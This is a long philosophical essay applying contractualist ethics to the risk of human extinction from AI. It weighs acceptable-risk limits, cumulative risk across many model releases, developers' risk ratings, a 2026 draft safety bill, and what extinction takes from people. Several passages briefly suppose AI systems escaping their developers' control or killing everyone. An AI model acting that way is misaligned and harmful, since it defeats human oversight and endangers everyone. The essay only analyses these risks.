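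The computer scientist Scott Aaronson gives a much looser figure in *Should GPT exist?*, a blog post from February 2023, when he was working on safety at OpenAI. He defines a person's "Faust parameter" as the highest probability of existential catastrophe they would accept in exchange for everyone learning the answers to humanity's greatest questions. He says his own "might be as high as 0.02".

Some readers took this 2% for an estimate of the danger. Aaronson corrects them in a later post, *Why am I not terrified of AI?*, but then also gives about 2% as his estimate of the probability that the race to build generative AI plays a central part in human extinction. Häggström treats the parameter as the highest extinction risk at which Aaronson would still allow AI development to continue. He says part of the justification is that AI might save us from other dangers, though the original definition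 mentions only knowledge as a benefit.

For someone with 40 years left to live, a 2% risk of death means an expected loss of 292 days, valued at about $200,000 if a life is worth $10 million. Some physicists might accept that loss to learn the true theory of quantum gravity, but Jeb, the Amish farmer, probably wouldn't. A person's Faust parameter is evidence of the risk that person would accept, not a reason for anyone else to accept it.

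Aaronson's other argument is more promising for a contractualist. He thinks the AI race is at least about as likely to be central to saving humanity as to destroying it. Suppose it has a 2% chance of causing extinction and a 3% chance of preventing an extinction that would otherwise happen. Everyone's risk of dying in an extinction then falls by one percentage point, so nobody has a complaint against the race when the alternative is no AI. People could still complain if slower development would give them the same protection at less risk.

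Stuart Russell has proposed a far stricter limit. In *We could coexist with superintelligent AI. But we don’t understand the risks* (2025), he starts from an acceptable meltdown risk for nuclear power of one in ten million a year and concludes that the limit for extinction should be between one in 100 million and one in a billion. Shortform's summary of a podcast interview with him puts the limit at less than one in 100 million a year. Even the lowest reference probability, 0.1% over 25 years, is at least 4,000 times this limit when averaged per year.

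| Proposed by | Limit | Event | Expected loss for someone with 40 years left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compton, as Buck reported | 3 in a million, once | Destruction of life on Earth | About an hour |
| Aaronson | 2%, once | Existential catastrophe | 292 days |
| Russell | 1 in 100 million to 1 in a billion, every year | Human extinction | 1 to 13 seconds a year |

Russell's limit for extinction is 10 to 100 times stricter than his figure for a meltdown. An ex ante contractualist could defend this gap without counting how many people die, because someone living near a meltdown might survive it, but no one would survive extinction. If a meltdown had a 1% to 10% chance of killing a particular neighbour, a one-in-ten-million meltdown risk would put that neighbour's annual risk of death between one in a billion and one in 100 million, which matches Russell's range. Russell doesn't give this reason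 himself, and it supports his limit only if the meltdown figure is the right starting point. HSE's limit for the public is a thousand times looser than that figure.

The physicist Max Tegmark wants AI companies to calculate what he calls the "Compton constant", the probability that we will lose control of superintelligent AI. *Film review Oppenheimer (2023), runaway fusion, and runaway AI* (2025) reports him saying that it isn't enough for companies to feel good about the risk. He hopes that a figure agreed by several companies would create the political will for global safety rules. Governments would still have to decide what probability is too high. The probability of losing control may also differ from the probability of extinction, since people might survive a loss of control.

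### AI laws and company policies

No AI law, company framework or bill seems to set a maximum probability of extinction. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025) found that no AI developer explicitly set a risk tolerance that combined probability with severity. It argues that regulators should eventually set one through a democratically legitimate process, as they do in other high-risk industries, and that companies should state their own until then.

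Companies mostly use capability thresholds instead. If tests show that a model can do something dangerous, such as giving meaningful help to someone building a biological weapon, the company has to add safeguards or delay the release. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) observes that phrases such as "meaningful uplift" identify a real danger but aren't precise enough to enforce consistently. A capability threshold also doesn't specify how likely Lena, who is 20 and healthy, is to die once the safeguards are in place, and her complaint depends on that probability.

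Some policies compare what people could do with a model to what they could do without it. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one developer that sets its thresholds by how far a model would "uniquely enable" someone to carry out a catastrophic attack. Under a rule like this, a very dangerous model might pass because a rival's model is already just as dangerous.

Under Anthropic's draft federal bill, which Politico published in October 2026, the government could block a model only if it imminently risked killing or injuring more than 50 people or causing over $1 billion in damage, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Pitches AI Safety Bill to Lawmakers* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) adds that the injuries would have to be serious and the risk foreseeable. The danger would also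 have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. The wording resembles that of California's AI laws, including SB 53.

The bill and HSE's societal criterion both happen to use the figure of 50 people. HSE combines it with a maximum frequency of 1 in 5,000 a year, but the bill gives no probability and relies on the word "imminent". Suppose evaluators conclude that a model has a 10% chance of killing everyone within the next 25 years. A judge who takes "imminent" to mean that disaster is probably about to happen would let the company release the model, but one who takes it to mean that disaster could happen at any moment might block the release.

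The procedure also favours release. To block a model, the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court, which would owe no deference to the department or to the independent evaluators. Hashim (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that the court would have to consider how blocking the model would harm its developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode notes that the bill contains no instruction to consider the harm of releasing the model. A contractualist would want the court to consider both George's complaint about delay and Lena's complaint about the launch.

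Anthropic has promised to revise part of the draft. Its head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, says the draft doesn't include everything the company would like to see in law (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*). Russell told NDTV in 2026 that governments should set an acceptable level of risk for each type of consequence.

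### Could a contractualist defend a fixed limit?

HSE bases its upper limit on the idea that everyone has an unconditional right to a certain level of protection. This resembles contractualism in that each person can object without combining their complaint with anyone else's. But the complaint formula doesn't support HSE's claim that a risk above the limit is normally unacceptable whatever the benefits.

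Suppose launching immediately carries a 1% risk of extinction and waiting five years would remove that risk. Launching would expose everyone at once to as much risk as the British limit allows over a century. George's complaint against waiting amounts to about nine years of life, while Lena's complaint against launching amounts to nine months. If we compare complaints one at a time, George's is stronger, so a contractualist who wants to enforce the limit against him needs another reason, such as a right not to be put in danger without consent.

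The limit is easier to defend as a rule for ordinary cases. It applies when someone imposes a risk on the public "in the wider interest of society", where each person's share of the benefit is often modest. At $10 million per life, avoiding a 1 in 10,000 annual risk of death is worth $1,000 a year. Few products are worth that much more to a person than a safer alternative, so the rule will usually lead to the same decision as comparing complaints. It gives the wrong result for people like George, who have years of life to gain. HSE allows exceptions, and a contractualist would probably need to use them for medical benefits.

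A fixed limit can be justified even if it seems arbitrary to choose 1 in 10,000 over 1 in 8,000. Nobody thinks we should abolish speed limits because 30 miles an hour is no more special than 31. Contractualists assess principles, and Lena can reasonably reject having no limit, while George can reasonably reject a limit of one in a trillion because that amounts to demanding proof of complete safety. Many numbers in between might be acceptable to both, and a legislature can choose one.

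The limit should be about 0.05% if people have no more at stake than Tom, who would lose $5,000 worth of better software during a five-year delay, but it could be as high as 8.7% if some of them are in George's position.

Regulators can also ban something without setting a numerical risk limit. Britain has prohibited 2-naphthylamine, a chemical that causes cancer, since 1967. HSE explains that it was so dangerous and so hard to contain that regulators could not be confident any precaution would work. If nobody can tell whether an AI system meets a numerical limit, a ban of this kind may be the better approach.

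Ignoring risks below a *de minimis* threshold is harder to justify. Even HSE expects companies to reduce broadly acceptable risks wherever that is reasonably practicable. It points out that a risk of one in a million a year is tiny compared with the average person's risk of death, which is about one in a hundred a year averaged over a lifetime. It also argues that some low-risk activities make people safer overall. Electricity kills a few people every year, but it also runs life-support machines. That argument doesn't cover a risk that brings no benefit.

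Some safety writers think extinction is too severe for this kind of weighing. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) says its severity would appear to be infinite in a standard risk assessment, and suggests keeping the risk as low as reasonably practicable instead. But if the severity were infinite, no precaution that lowered the risk could be too expensive, so this rule would not set a limit either. Contractualists avoid the problem because they compare losses to individuals, and the most any one person can lose is finite.

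They have more trouble explaining why a company should pay to remove a very small risk. HSE says its approach to tolerable and broadly acceptable risks is mainly about balancing costs and benefits, which means adding up the benefits to different people. Suppose a $100 million safety test would remove a one-in-a-million risk of extinction. The test would save 8,200 lives on average, but it is worth only about $10 to each person. If the company's 1,000 shareholders had to pay $100,000 each, each would have a stronger complaint than anyone the test protects, unless they were so rich that they would hardly notice the loss. A contractualist could reply that the cost should be shared more widely, since it comes to just over one cent each when divided among everyone the test protects.

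## When each decision adds only a little risk

The risk of AI extinction comes from many separate decisions, such as companies approving training runs and releases or investors buying shares, and nobody decides whether to accept the total. If each decision adds a risk of one in 10,000, discounting complaints by their probability makes every complaint weak again. For a person with 40 years left, that risk means an expected loss of a day and a half, or about $1,000 if a life is valued at $10 million. Some users might gain that much from a single upgrade. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), the new models produce output up to 30% faster than the previous versions and cost less.

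An investor's contribution to the risk can be much smaller. Associated Press' *Risks Spelled Out for Anthropic Investors Include Possible Harms From Runaway AI* (2026) reports Anthropic's warning that its models might develop too quickly for it to put adequate safety measures in place. Suppose, purely for illustration, that $50 billion of new investment would add one percentage point to the risk of extinction. Someone who invests $5,000 then adds a risk of one in a billion, which shortens each person's life expectancy by little more than a second. A utilitarian would count the same investment as eight expected deaths.

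### How the risks add up

Suppose *N* decisions follow one another, and each has a probability *r* of causing extinction if we have survived the earlier ones. Then

*total risk = 1 − (1 − r)^N*

| Risk per decision | Number of decisions | Total risk |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 100 | 1% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 500 | 4.9% |
| 2% | 10 | 18% |
| 2% | 35 | 51% |

Häggström warns about the last row because someone whose Faust parameter is 2% might apply it separately to GPT-5, GPT-6 and every new version of Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek. If each release carried a 2% risk, extinction would be more likely than survival after 35 releases. Anthropic alone released at least four models between June and November 2026, and six developers releasing at that pace would reach 35 in under a year.

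The formula assumes that *r* stays the same from one release to the next. A release that goes well is some evidence that the next one will too, but the next model is usually more capable, which may make it more dangerous. If a single hidden flaw would make all 35 releases deadly, and there is a 2% chance that it exists, the total risk is only 2%. We need some idea of why a release might be dangerous to add up the risks.

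Contractualists can add these risks together because successive releases endanger the same people. What they object to is combining different people's complaints. Rüger quotes C. S. Lewis's remark that when two people have toothache, nobody suffers the sum of their pain. But Lena, who is 20, runs all 35 risks herself, so adding them doesn't combine her complaint with anyone else's.

### Steps that pass separately and fail together

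If every release gave each person better prospects, the whole series would too. The trouble starts when different people benefit each time.

Suppose developers release 500 models, each of which adds a one-in-10,000 risk of extinction. Each model gives an extra month of life to a different five-hundredth of the world's population, perhaps the people with one disease, and nothing to anyone else. The patients lose a month if the developer cancels a release, while everyone else loses a day and a half of life expectancy if it goes ahead. Pairwise comparison therefore favours the patients all 500 times. After all the releases, everyone has gained a month but lost nearly two years of life expectancy.

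So a set of permissible steps can be impermissible together, at least if contractualists start afresh with each decision. Everyone has a complaint against the whole series, and nobody has a complaint against abandoning it at the outset. (If people didn't know which model would help them, they would object to the very first release, because a 1-in-500 chance of an extra month is worth less than an hour and a half.)

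Frick's decomposition test doesn't detect this problem, because he designed it for policies, such as the draft for medical experiments, that look good as a whole but contain a step nobody can justify. The 500 releases look justifiable one at a time but not together.

Frick does argue from the parts to the whole when he treats Vaccine 2 as a million separate gambles, one for each child. This is plausible for vaccines because one child's gamble doesn't change any other child's odds. We can't divide AI releases in the same way, since a release to help some patients endangers everybody.

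Rüger thinks Frick's reasoning goes wrong even for vaccines. Imagine one that fails exactly 1,000 children because of their genes. Doctors have tested every child, but their computer system broke down before they could match the results to names. As far as anyone can tell, each child's prospects are as good as with Vaccine 2, so Frick has to permit this vaccine. Yet he forbids Vaccine 3, which differs only in that the doctors know the names.

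Rüger then adds another vaccine that would fail a different 1,000 unknown children. We choose between the two at random and pick the first, but before anyone receives it, the doctors recover the list of children it would fail. On Frick's view, these children now have by far the strongest complaint, so we should switch. Rüger thinks we clearly should not, because nothing about the vaccines has changed and switching would only hold a second lottery, to the detriment of other children.

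The case shows how much a step-by-step assessment depends on what people learn between the steps. For AI, learning is the best reason to take small steps. If each release showed whether the next would be dangerous, developers could stop in time, and 35 cautious releases might carry less risk than one large leap. But small steps don't have this advantage if developers learn nothing between releases.

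### The risk that would exist anyway

A developer might say that its decision adds no risk because a rival would go ahead anyway. The complaint formula seems to support this. If a rival would launch an identical system tomorrow, cancelling today's launch would leave Lena's prospects almost unchanged, so she would have almost no complaint.

This argument works only if one launch would replace the other. If the rival launches as well, the risks accumulate. Two launches with independent 10% risks give a total risk of 19%, so the second adds nine percentage points, and the rival's plans do little to excuse it.

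Even then, judging each company by the risk it adds has a strange result. The table shows five companies whose launches carry separate, equal risks.

| Risk from each launch | Total risk from all five | Fall in total risk if one company stops |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4.9% | 1 point |
| 5% | 23% | 4.1 points |
| 20% | 67% | 8.2 points |
| 50% | 97% | 3.1 points |

If five companies each make a launch that has a 50% chance of killing everyone, one company makes less difference by stopping than it would if each launch had a 5% chance, because the other four would probably kill everyone anyway. People would therefore have a weaker complaint against each of the more reckless companies.

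In *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, Thorstad (2023) finds a similar effect in estimates of the value of preventing extinction. In one model, a $250 billion programme reduces the risk of biological catastrophe by 1% of its current level. The programme costs at most 50 cents per year of life saved if all extinction risks together come to 1% a century, but between $50 and $200 if they come to 20%, because something else may well kill the people it saves. This risk from other sources matters to a donor choosing where to spend money, but it is a poor defence for companies that create it for one another.

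Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) distinguishes between the "marginal" risk that the company's systems add to the risk from other developers and the "absolute" risk there would be if every developer had similar models and practices. It also acknowledges that Anthropic may speed up its rivals, who might train their own models on the outputs of Anthropic's, work out how it made its advances, or attract more investment because it has shown that AI is profitable. Anthropic says it isn't obvious whether faster development raises or lowers the overall risk, but calls these effects "meaningful caveats" to its conclusion that the risks are low. A company that cites its rivals as a reason to go ahead should count how much it helps them.

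Anthropic also argues that staying at the forefront lets it develop safety practices that others can copy. A contractualist can accept this kind of argument. If a careful company's launch carried a 5% risk but prevented a rival's launch that carried a 10% risk, everyone would be safer, and nobody could object that cancelling the careful company's launch would have been better for them. But several rivals may each believe they are the careful one.

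### A licence for everyone

Scanlon's theory gives a more general answer, because it tests principles instead of single acts. A principle that lets developers launch whenever a rival would launch if they didn't applies to the rivals too. Five companies could each cite the other four, so all five would be permitted to launch. Lena can object to this principle by comparing it with one under which they all wait.

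The same goes for small risks. Suppose a principle permits any release that adds an extinction risk of no more than one in 10,000. If ten developers each release five models a year at that limit, their 500 releases over ten years will carry a total risk of 4.9%. If we treat the whole risk as immediate, this lowers Lena's life expectancy by almost three of her 60 remaining years. Her complaint is against the principle as a whole, so developers can't answer it by pointing out how little risk each release adds. This doesn't prove that she can reasonably reject the principle, because George, who is about 80 and may die waiting for new treatments, still has his complaint against delay.

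It is harder to say what a company should do if its rivals won't follow a principle that everyone ought to follow. If it stopped alone, people might be no safer. I think a reasonable principle would let a company take account of rivals who refuse to stop, but would also require it to support an enforceable agreement and to stop if the others do. A company that lobbied against such an agreement could not use the lack of one as an excuse.

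### Problems that need many people's help

General principles are less useful when a shared problem requires people to help rather than refrain from acting. Limiting climate change and preventing war between great powers take the work of many people who individually make little difference. If contractualists always put the strongest individual claim first, it is not clear who would be left to do this work.

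Suppose 10,000 safety researchers each lower the risk of extinction by one in a million, so that together they lower it by one percentage point. Each could instead cure one patient who will otherwise die. A single researcher's safety work adds about 21 minutes of expected life for each person with 40 years left, so the patient has by far the stronger claim. If all the researchers reason this way, they save 10,000 patients but leave everyone's risk of death one percentage point higher, which means 82 million more expected deaths. The researchers may not be obliged to give up their careers, since contractualism limits the sacrifices people have to make for others, but a government that pays their salaries can't rely on that limit.

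One reply is that opportunities to help run out. Once everyone who needs a bed net has one, people can turn to other problems. But there will be dying patients for a very long time.

Contractualists might instead ask people to choose a principle before anyone knows who will fall ill. Each person has about a one-in-820,000 chance of being among the 10,000 patients, far below 1%, so everyone would want the researchers to stay where they are. The decomposition test rules out this approach, because someone will eventually have to justify the decision to a patient who is certain to die as a result.

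Frick discusses this conflict using a case called Miners. Jones is trapped in a mine, and the money needed to rescue him could instead lower the risk of a fatal accident from 3% to 1% for each of 100 other miners. That would save two lives on average, but Frick would rescue Jones. If all 101 miners had chosen beforehand, knowing that one of them would be trapped but not which one, they would have preferred the safety work. Each had only about a 1% chance of needing the rescue, while the safety work would lower the risk by two percentage points for everyone who wasn't trapped.

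With 1,000 other miners, the safety work would save 20 lives on average. Frick admits that around this point his theory "goes too far", and lets the greater loss of life override it. Rüger replies that *ex post* contractualists can also let other considerations override their theory whenever it gives unwelcome results, and doubts that a theory that relies so heavily on such considerations is worth much. The objection is fair, but without them, the *ex ante* view has no good explanation of why the government should keep the 10,000 researchers at work.

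### Choosing what to assess

A developer would probably prefer that we judge one release at a time, while a critic would want us to judge the whole AI race. We can at least require that the risks and benefits we compare come from the same set of decisions, so that we don't pick whichever set gives the answer we want.

Suppose 35 releases would each carry a 2% risk and together give everyone 20 more years of life, or about seven months per release. The table compares releasing the systems with never building them, treating all the risks as immediate.

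| What we compare | Lena, with 60 years left | George, with 8 years left |
|---|---|---|
| One release and its own benefits | Loses 8 months | Gains 5 months |
| All 35 releases and all their benefits | Loses 20 years 7 months | Gains 5 years 10 months |
| One release and the benefits of all 35 | Gains 18 years 5 months | Gains 19 years 5 months |

In the first two rows, Lena's complaint against going ahead is stronger than George's complaint against stopping. The gamble looks excellent for both in the last row, but only because that row leaves out 34 of the risks. A critic can make the opposite mistake by comparing the danger of the whole race with the convenience of one new model.

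Matching risks to benefits isn't enough when different people benefit at each step. The 500 releases each passed when judged separately, even though we counted each model's benefits correctly. In such cases it is better to assess the whole programme, because we can then see each person's total gain and loss. But a programme could be beneficial overall and still include a useless and risky release, much as Curran's programmes of flood protection could include a broken warning system. We should therefore ask both whether the programme is justifiable and whether each release improves it.

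Thorstad distinguishes period risk, such as the probability of extinction in one century, from cumulative risk over many centuries, and argues that longtermists mistakenly focus on cumulative risk. For example, Bostrom describes cutting extinction risk by a millionth of a percentage point as a tiny change. But Thorstad points out that for humanity to have even a millionth of a percent chance of surviving the billion years Bostrom considers, the risk must be under two in a million per century. Many longtermists put this century's risk at 15% to 20%. People today can't do much about the risks of distant centuries, so they may be unable to achieve even a seemingly tiny reduction in cumulative risk.

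This is compatible with Häggström's advice, though it looks like the opposite. Lena's complaint covers her own lifetime, not a billion years, and the next few dozen releases may all happen within her lifetime. We should count those that today's decisions would permit or make more likely. If a company could easily stop after its next release, it may be right to assess that release alone. If it has already committed to the following ten, its board should assess all of them together. No company can approve or cancel the whole race, but governments can regulate it.

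### How developers assess their models

Anthropic assesses each major model before release, largely by comparing it with earlier ones. In its November 2026 assessment of Claude Mythos 5.2, it rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment (an AI system acting against its developers' intentions) as "low". Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, tentatively agrees. But on biological weapons, where the model had improved modestly, Mowshowitz writes that "the frog continues to boil". This step seems unlikely to have gone too far, but a future one might, and Mowshowitz isn't convinced that the tests would catch it in advance.

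The ratings change less often than the models do. Anthropic rated Claude Mythos 5 "very low" in June. The company moved to "low" in August because of recent cybersecurity incidents, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), and kept that rating for Claude Fable 5.1, Claude Opus 5.5 and Mythos 5.2. Yet METR (2026), which evaluates AI systems, considered Mythos 5.2 a "substantial step above" Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable answers.

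Nobody can add up ratings like these without knowing what probabilities they stand for. If "low" meant a 0.1% risk of extinction per release, the total risk over 35 releases would be 3.4%. If it meant 1%, the total would be 30%.

OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, from 2023, also assessed one model at a time. As Häggström describes it, the company rated each model from "low" to "critical" in four areas: cybersecurity, weapons of mass destruction, persuasion and autonomy. The highest of the four became the overall rating. If each area carried an independent 1% risk, the total risk would be about 3.9%, but the model would get the same rating as one with a 1% risk in a single area.

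Anthropic's risk reports come closest to assessing the total risk. The February report covers all the company's activities, including models it uses only internally, but it assesses four kinds of danger separately and doesn't combine the results. The August report also covers Model 2, which appeared stronger than Mythos and which Anthropic had no plans to release.

Outside reviewers have examined parts of the August report. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed its early warning threshold. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relies entirely on the August report. Anthropic could have vetoed this second review, but didn't ask for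 any redactions.

Even Anthropic's "absolute" risk is the risk in a hypothetical industry where every developer resembles Anthropic. It leaves out the extra danger from less careful companies and the cumulative risk of future releases. No developer or regulator seems to publish an estimate that includes both.

Regulators could set a limit on total risk and divide it among releases. If they applied the British limit of 1 in 10,000 a year to the whole industry, and ten developers each released five models a year, each release could add a risk of only two in a million. A rating of "low" can't show whether a model meets that limit.

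## What people would lose besides their own lives

So far, each person's complaint about extinction has counted only the years of life they would lose. Extinction would also kill their children and friends, end any work they hoped others would continue, and leave nobody to remember them. If these count as losses to the person, extinction gives each of us a stronger complaint than an ordinary death does at the same probability:

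*complaint against extinction = probability × (value of the lost years + other losses)*

Each person's risk of death is the same whether or not everyone would die together, so the fact that everyone would die can strengthen a person's complaint only by making their loss larger. That larger loss is still discounted by its probability. If losing everything besides their own life were as bad for someone as dying, a 1% risk of extinction would be as objectionable as an ordinary 2% risk of death. For someone with 40 years left to live, the expected loss from a one-in-a-million risk of extinction would be equivalent to 42 minutes of life instead of 21.

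### Which losses contractualists can count

The philosopher Elizabeth Finneron-Burns considers four reasons for thinking extinction wrong in *What's Wrong with Human Extinction?* (2017):

1. It would prevent a vast number of people from being born.
2. It would end rational life and civilisation.
3. It would cause existing people pain or an early death.
4. It would cause existing people psychological trauma.

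She argues that a contractualist can use only the last two. The first fails because someone who never exists cannot be wronged, and we owe nobody a justification for not creating them. The second fails because it appeals to the value of rational life in itself, which is an impersonal reason. For Scanlon, we respect the value of rational beings by treating them in ways we could justify to them, and this doesn't require us to make sure there are more of them.

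Extinction therefore need not be wrong. If everyone freely decided not to have children, and nobody suffered as a result, Finneron-Burns's contractualist would have no objection. Kaczmarek and Beard, in *Human Extinction and Our Obligations to the Past*, reply that even a unanimous decision would wrong our forebears, who sacrificed "life, limb and livelihood" for posterity. So a soldier who died for his country's future might have a complaint, if the dead can have complaints. But his complaint would also be discounted by the probability of extinction, and a 1% risk of making his sacrifice less worthwhile seems a weak objection compared with a living person's 1% risk of death.

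The third reason covers the loss of life, which we have already counted. Only psychological trauma could add to that loss, and people would suffer it only if they knew what was coming. If an AI system killed everyone overnight without warning, nobody would have time to grieve for the future.

### Why other people's survival matters to us

Samuel Scheffler thinks we have much more at stake in humanity's survival than we usually notice. In *The Afterlife* (2012), he asks you to imagine that you will live a normal lifespan, but that an asteroid will destroy the Earth thirty days after your death. Few of us would be indifferent to this, even though we would already be dead. A cancer researcher works happily now, knowing that she may die before anyone finds a cure. But if she knew about the asteroid, she would probably see much less point in her work, since a cure might be decades away and would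 be useful only if there were patients to take it.

The deaths of our loved ones might explain the whole reaction to the asteroid collision, so Scheffler turns to P. D. James's novel *Children of Men*, in which humans have become infertile and nobody has been born for more than 25 years. Everyone can still live a full life, but Scheffler finds it plausible that people in such a world would become apathetic and lose confidence in the value of much of what they do. If so, the arrival of people we will never meet "matters more to us than our own survival", at least in some respects, since everyone now alive will die within about a century and no government treats this as an emergency.

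Scheffler doubts that the infertile world would be a catastrophe only because the last people would have no one to look after them in old age. He argues that they would hardly be content even if robots could provide the care. He also doubts that they would merely be disappointed after growing up expecting humanity to continue, because people who had always known they were the last generation might never have gained any confidence in their projects.

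Scheffler admits that all of this is speculation about how people would react. Mark Johnston, who reviewed the lectures for Boston Review, finds the demoralisation understandable. But Gray (2017), in *Scheffler’s “Afterlife Conjecture” is Not That Compelling*, argues that value and meaning might largely survive in both scenarios. Scheffler expects that some things would still matter, including friendship and relief from severe pain.

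For a contractualist, it matters a great deal whether people lose something because they believe humanity will end or because it actually ends. Scheffler distinguishes the claim that our projects matter *to us* only while we are confident that others will live on from the claim that many of them are *valuable* only if others really do. The thought experiments directly support the first claim. They show only that we tacitly accept the second, and Scheffler says we could be mistaken to do so.

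A sudden extinction would cause almost none of the first kind of loss, because the researcher would work contentedly until the day she died. But if the second claim is true, her years of work would have been worth less than she thought, and she would have lost something without finding out.

### A parent's complaint

Nadia has 40 years left to live and two young children. A 1% risk that she alone dies lowers her life expectancy by 146 days, and so does a 1% risk that she dies along with her children and everyone else.

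The second risk adds the deaths of Nadia's children, which most parents would consider far worse than their own, and the loss of whatever else she hoped would outlast her. She would also lose the comfort that Scheffler says people take in dying while others still love them, which makes the future feel "more like a party one had to leave early" than a gathering of strangers.

But extinction would also prevent one kind of loss, because no one would be left to grieve. If only Nadia dies, Sam and Mia grow up without their mother, and her own parents may have to bury her. Avoiding that grief is little consolation, since Sam and Mia would much rather grieve than die.

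The comparison is slightly biased against extinction because it both puts the children in danger and makes everyone's deaths coincide. To isolate the effect of the deaths coinciding, we need a case in which every person in the world faces a separate 1% risk.

| Chance that | Only Nadia is at risk | Everyone has a separate 1% risk | 1% risk of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nadia dies | 1% | 1% | 1% |
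| At least one of her children dies | 0 | 1.99% | 1% |
| Nadia survives to mourn a child | 0 | 1.97% | 0 |
| A child survives to mourn Nadia | 1% | just under 1% | 0 |
| Nobody is left to remember them or carry on their work | 0 | practically 0 | 1% |

Sam and Mia are each as likely to die in the second case as in the third, but extinction would kill them both at once, and Nadia would not outlive them. Many parents dread outliving a child more than dying, so in this respect a shared risk may be less bad for her. Only the bottom row gives a clear reason against extinction in particular.

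### Counting the children once

Sam and Mia can also complain for themselves. If each has 70 years left, a 1% risk costs each of them 256 days of life expectancy, so their complaints are already stronger than their mother's, which is based on 146 days. It seems wrong to count Sam's death in his own complaint and then again in his mother's.

Pairwise comparison avoids the most obvious kind of double counting, because nobody adds Nadia's complaint to Sam's. Limited aggregation allows some complaints to be added together, so if all three people counted one another's deaths as heavily as their own, three deaths would appear in the total as nine.

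Even if different people's complaints are never added together, losses could still be aggregated within a single complaint. A man might care about every human being as much as he cares about himself. If he could include everyone's death in his own complaint, a 1% risk of extinction would give him a complaint equal to 82 million certain deaths. Pairwise comparison would then no longer prevent aggregation, because one person who cared enough could object on behalf of everyone.

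Contractualists can avoid counting other people's lost years as the complainant's burden by asking what those people's deaths would do to the complainant's own life. Nadia has spent years raising Sam and Mia, and it would be a loss to her if that came to nothing. The years the children would have lived are a loss to them. She might be willing to die to save either child, which would show how much she cares about them, but it wouldn't make their lost years a burden on her.

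This restriction also limits how much Scheffler's argument can contribute. Scheffler shows that we care about things other than our own experiences, but that alone doesn't establish that our own lives go worse when those things go badly.

### The value of humanity itself

Many people will feel that this leaves out the main reason to prevent extinction, which is that humanity is worth preserving. Frick agrees that this is a reason, and argues in *On the Survival of Humanity* (2017) that humanity has "final value", meaning it is valuable for its own sake. Fanciullo explains that Frick puts humanity in the same category as natural wonders and great works of art, and thinks that responding properly to its value requires being disposed to ensure its survival.

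If more human life is good, it might seem no worse for many trillions of people to live all at once and then die out than for the same number to live over a much longer period. Frick answers that we can cherish and protect something without wanting more instances of it. Finneron-Burns, in *‘Humanity’*, finds this answer incomplete because humanity is like a forest, which survives only if new trees replace the old, whereas we can preserve the Great Sphinx of Giza without building another. We can therefore allow humanity to die out if we value individual humans but have no reason to create more. To value humanity as something over and above individual humans, we need to know what that is.

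What Frick values might be humanity's capacities, such as reasoning, art and science. Finneron-Burns points out that humanity in this sense could outlive every human being. So AI systems that killed us all but continued our science might preserve part of what Frick values. Scheffler doubts that a new species of nonhuman persons would seem as good to us as our own survival, though it might be some consolation. It would not answer Nadia's complaint, because she would still die.

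Lenman (2002), in *On becoming extinct*, argues that since our species will die out at some point, it makes no difference from an impersonal point of view whether this happens sooner or later. Trisel (2004), in *Human Extinction and the Value of Our Efforts*, finds this argument convincing. Lenman still thinks that each generation has good reasons of its own to want successors. People want someone to come after them and think about them and their work, much as they want children. Other reasons can override these, for example if the successors would suffer terribly.

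Contractualists don't have to decide between Frick and Lenman on whether humanity's future matters impersonally. Even if Frick is right that it does, Scanlon's ban on impersonal reasons means the value of that future gives nobody a complaint. Without this ban, someone could reject a principle that would save George's life by pointing to the value of a cathedral or a coral reef. Frick's reason can still count in morality more broadly, but it would be weighed against contractualist duties rather than help determine what they are.

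Lenman's reasons are easier to use because they belong to particular people. A composer who has spent her life on a musical tradition may object that extinction would wreck her work, and this complaint is admissible under Scanlon's theory. The tradition's value helps explain why she had good reason to care about it, but the strength of her complaint depends on how much of her own life she loses. Her interest in being remembered is also much easier to satisfy than Frick's concern for humanity. Scheffler notes that we are rarely troubled by the thought that human life will end in billions of years. We seem to need it to last a good while after we die.

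### People who may never exist

If humanity survives, future people will far outnumber us, so it matters a great deal whether they can complain about the risk. Finneron-Burns's reason for excluding people who never exist is hard to reject within contractualism. The complaint formula compares how well a person does under two options, and a person doesn't exist under an option that prevents their birth. If people who never exist had a claim to be created, every couple who chose to stay childless would have to justify that choice to them.

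People who will exist raise a different difficulty, which Parfit called the non-identity problem. Each of us came from a particular egg and sperm (New Statesman, 2020), so if our parents had conceived a little later, they would have had a different child. Large policies affect when people meet and have children, so after a generation or two they change who is alive. Suppose a company launches superintelligence carelessly in 2030 and the world survives in poor condition. A woman born in 2070 can't say that caution would have made her better off, because she would probably never have been born if the company had been cautious.

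Contractualists have offered several ways around this. Rahul Kumar suggests that we owe justification to people as types, such as "the child this couple will have", whoever that child turns out to be. D. Valeska Martin takes up the idea of types in *Navigating Nonidentity*. In *Contractualism and the Non-Identity Problem* (2016), Finneron-Burns argues that a person could reasonably reject a principle that left them with a life barely worth living, even though they would not have existed without it. She thinks we owe justification to future people, but not to merely possible people.

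None of this supports an objection to extinction. If the launch kills everyone, the woman born in 2070 never exists, and nobody fills the role of "the child this couple will have". If the launch succeeds, she exists and may have an excellent life because of it. Future people therefore add nothing to the case against extinction, and Curran hardly needs to argue that their claims are weak.

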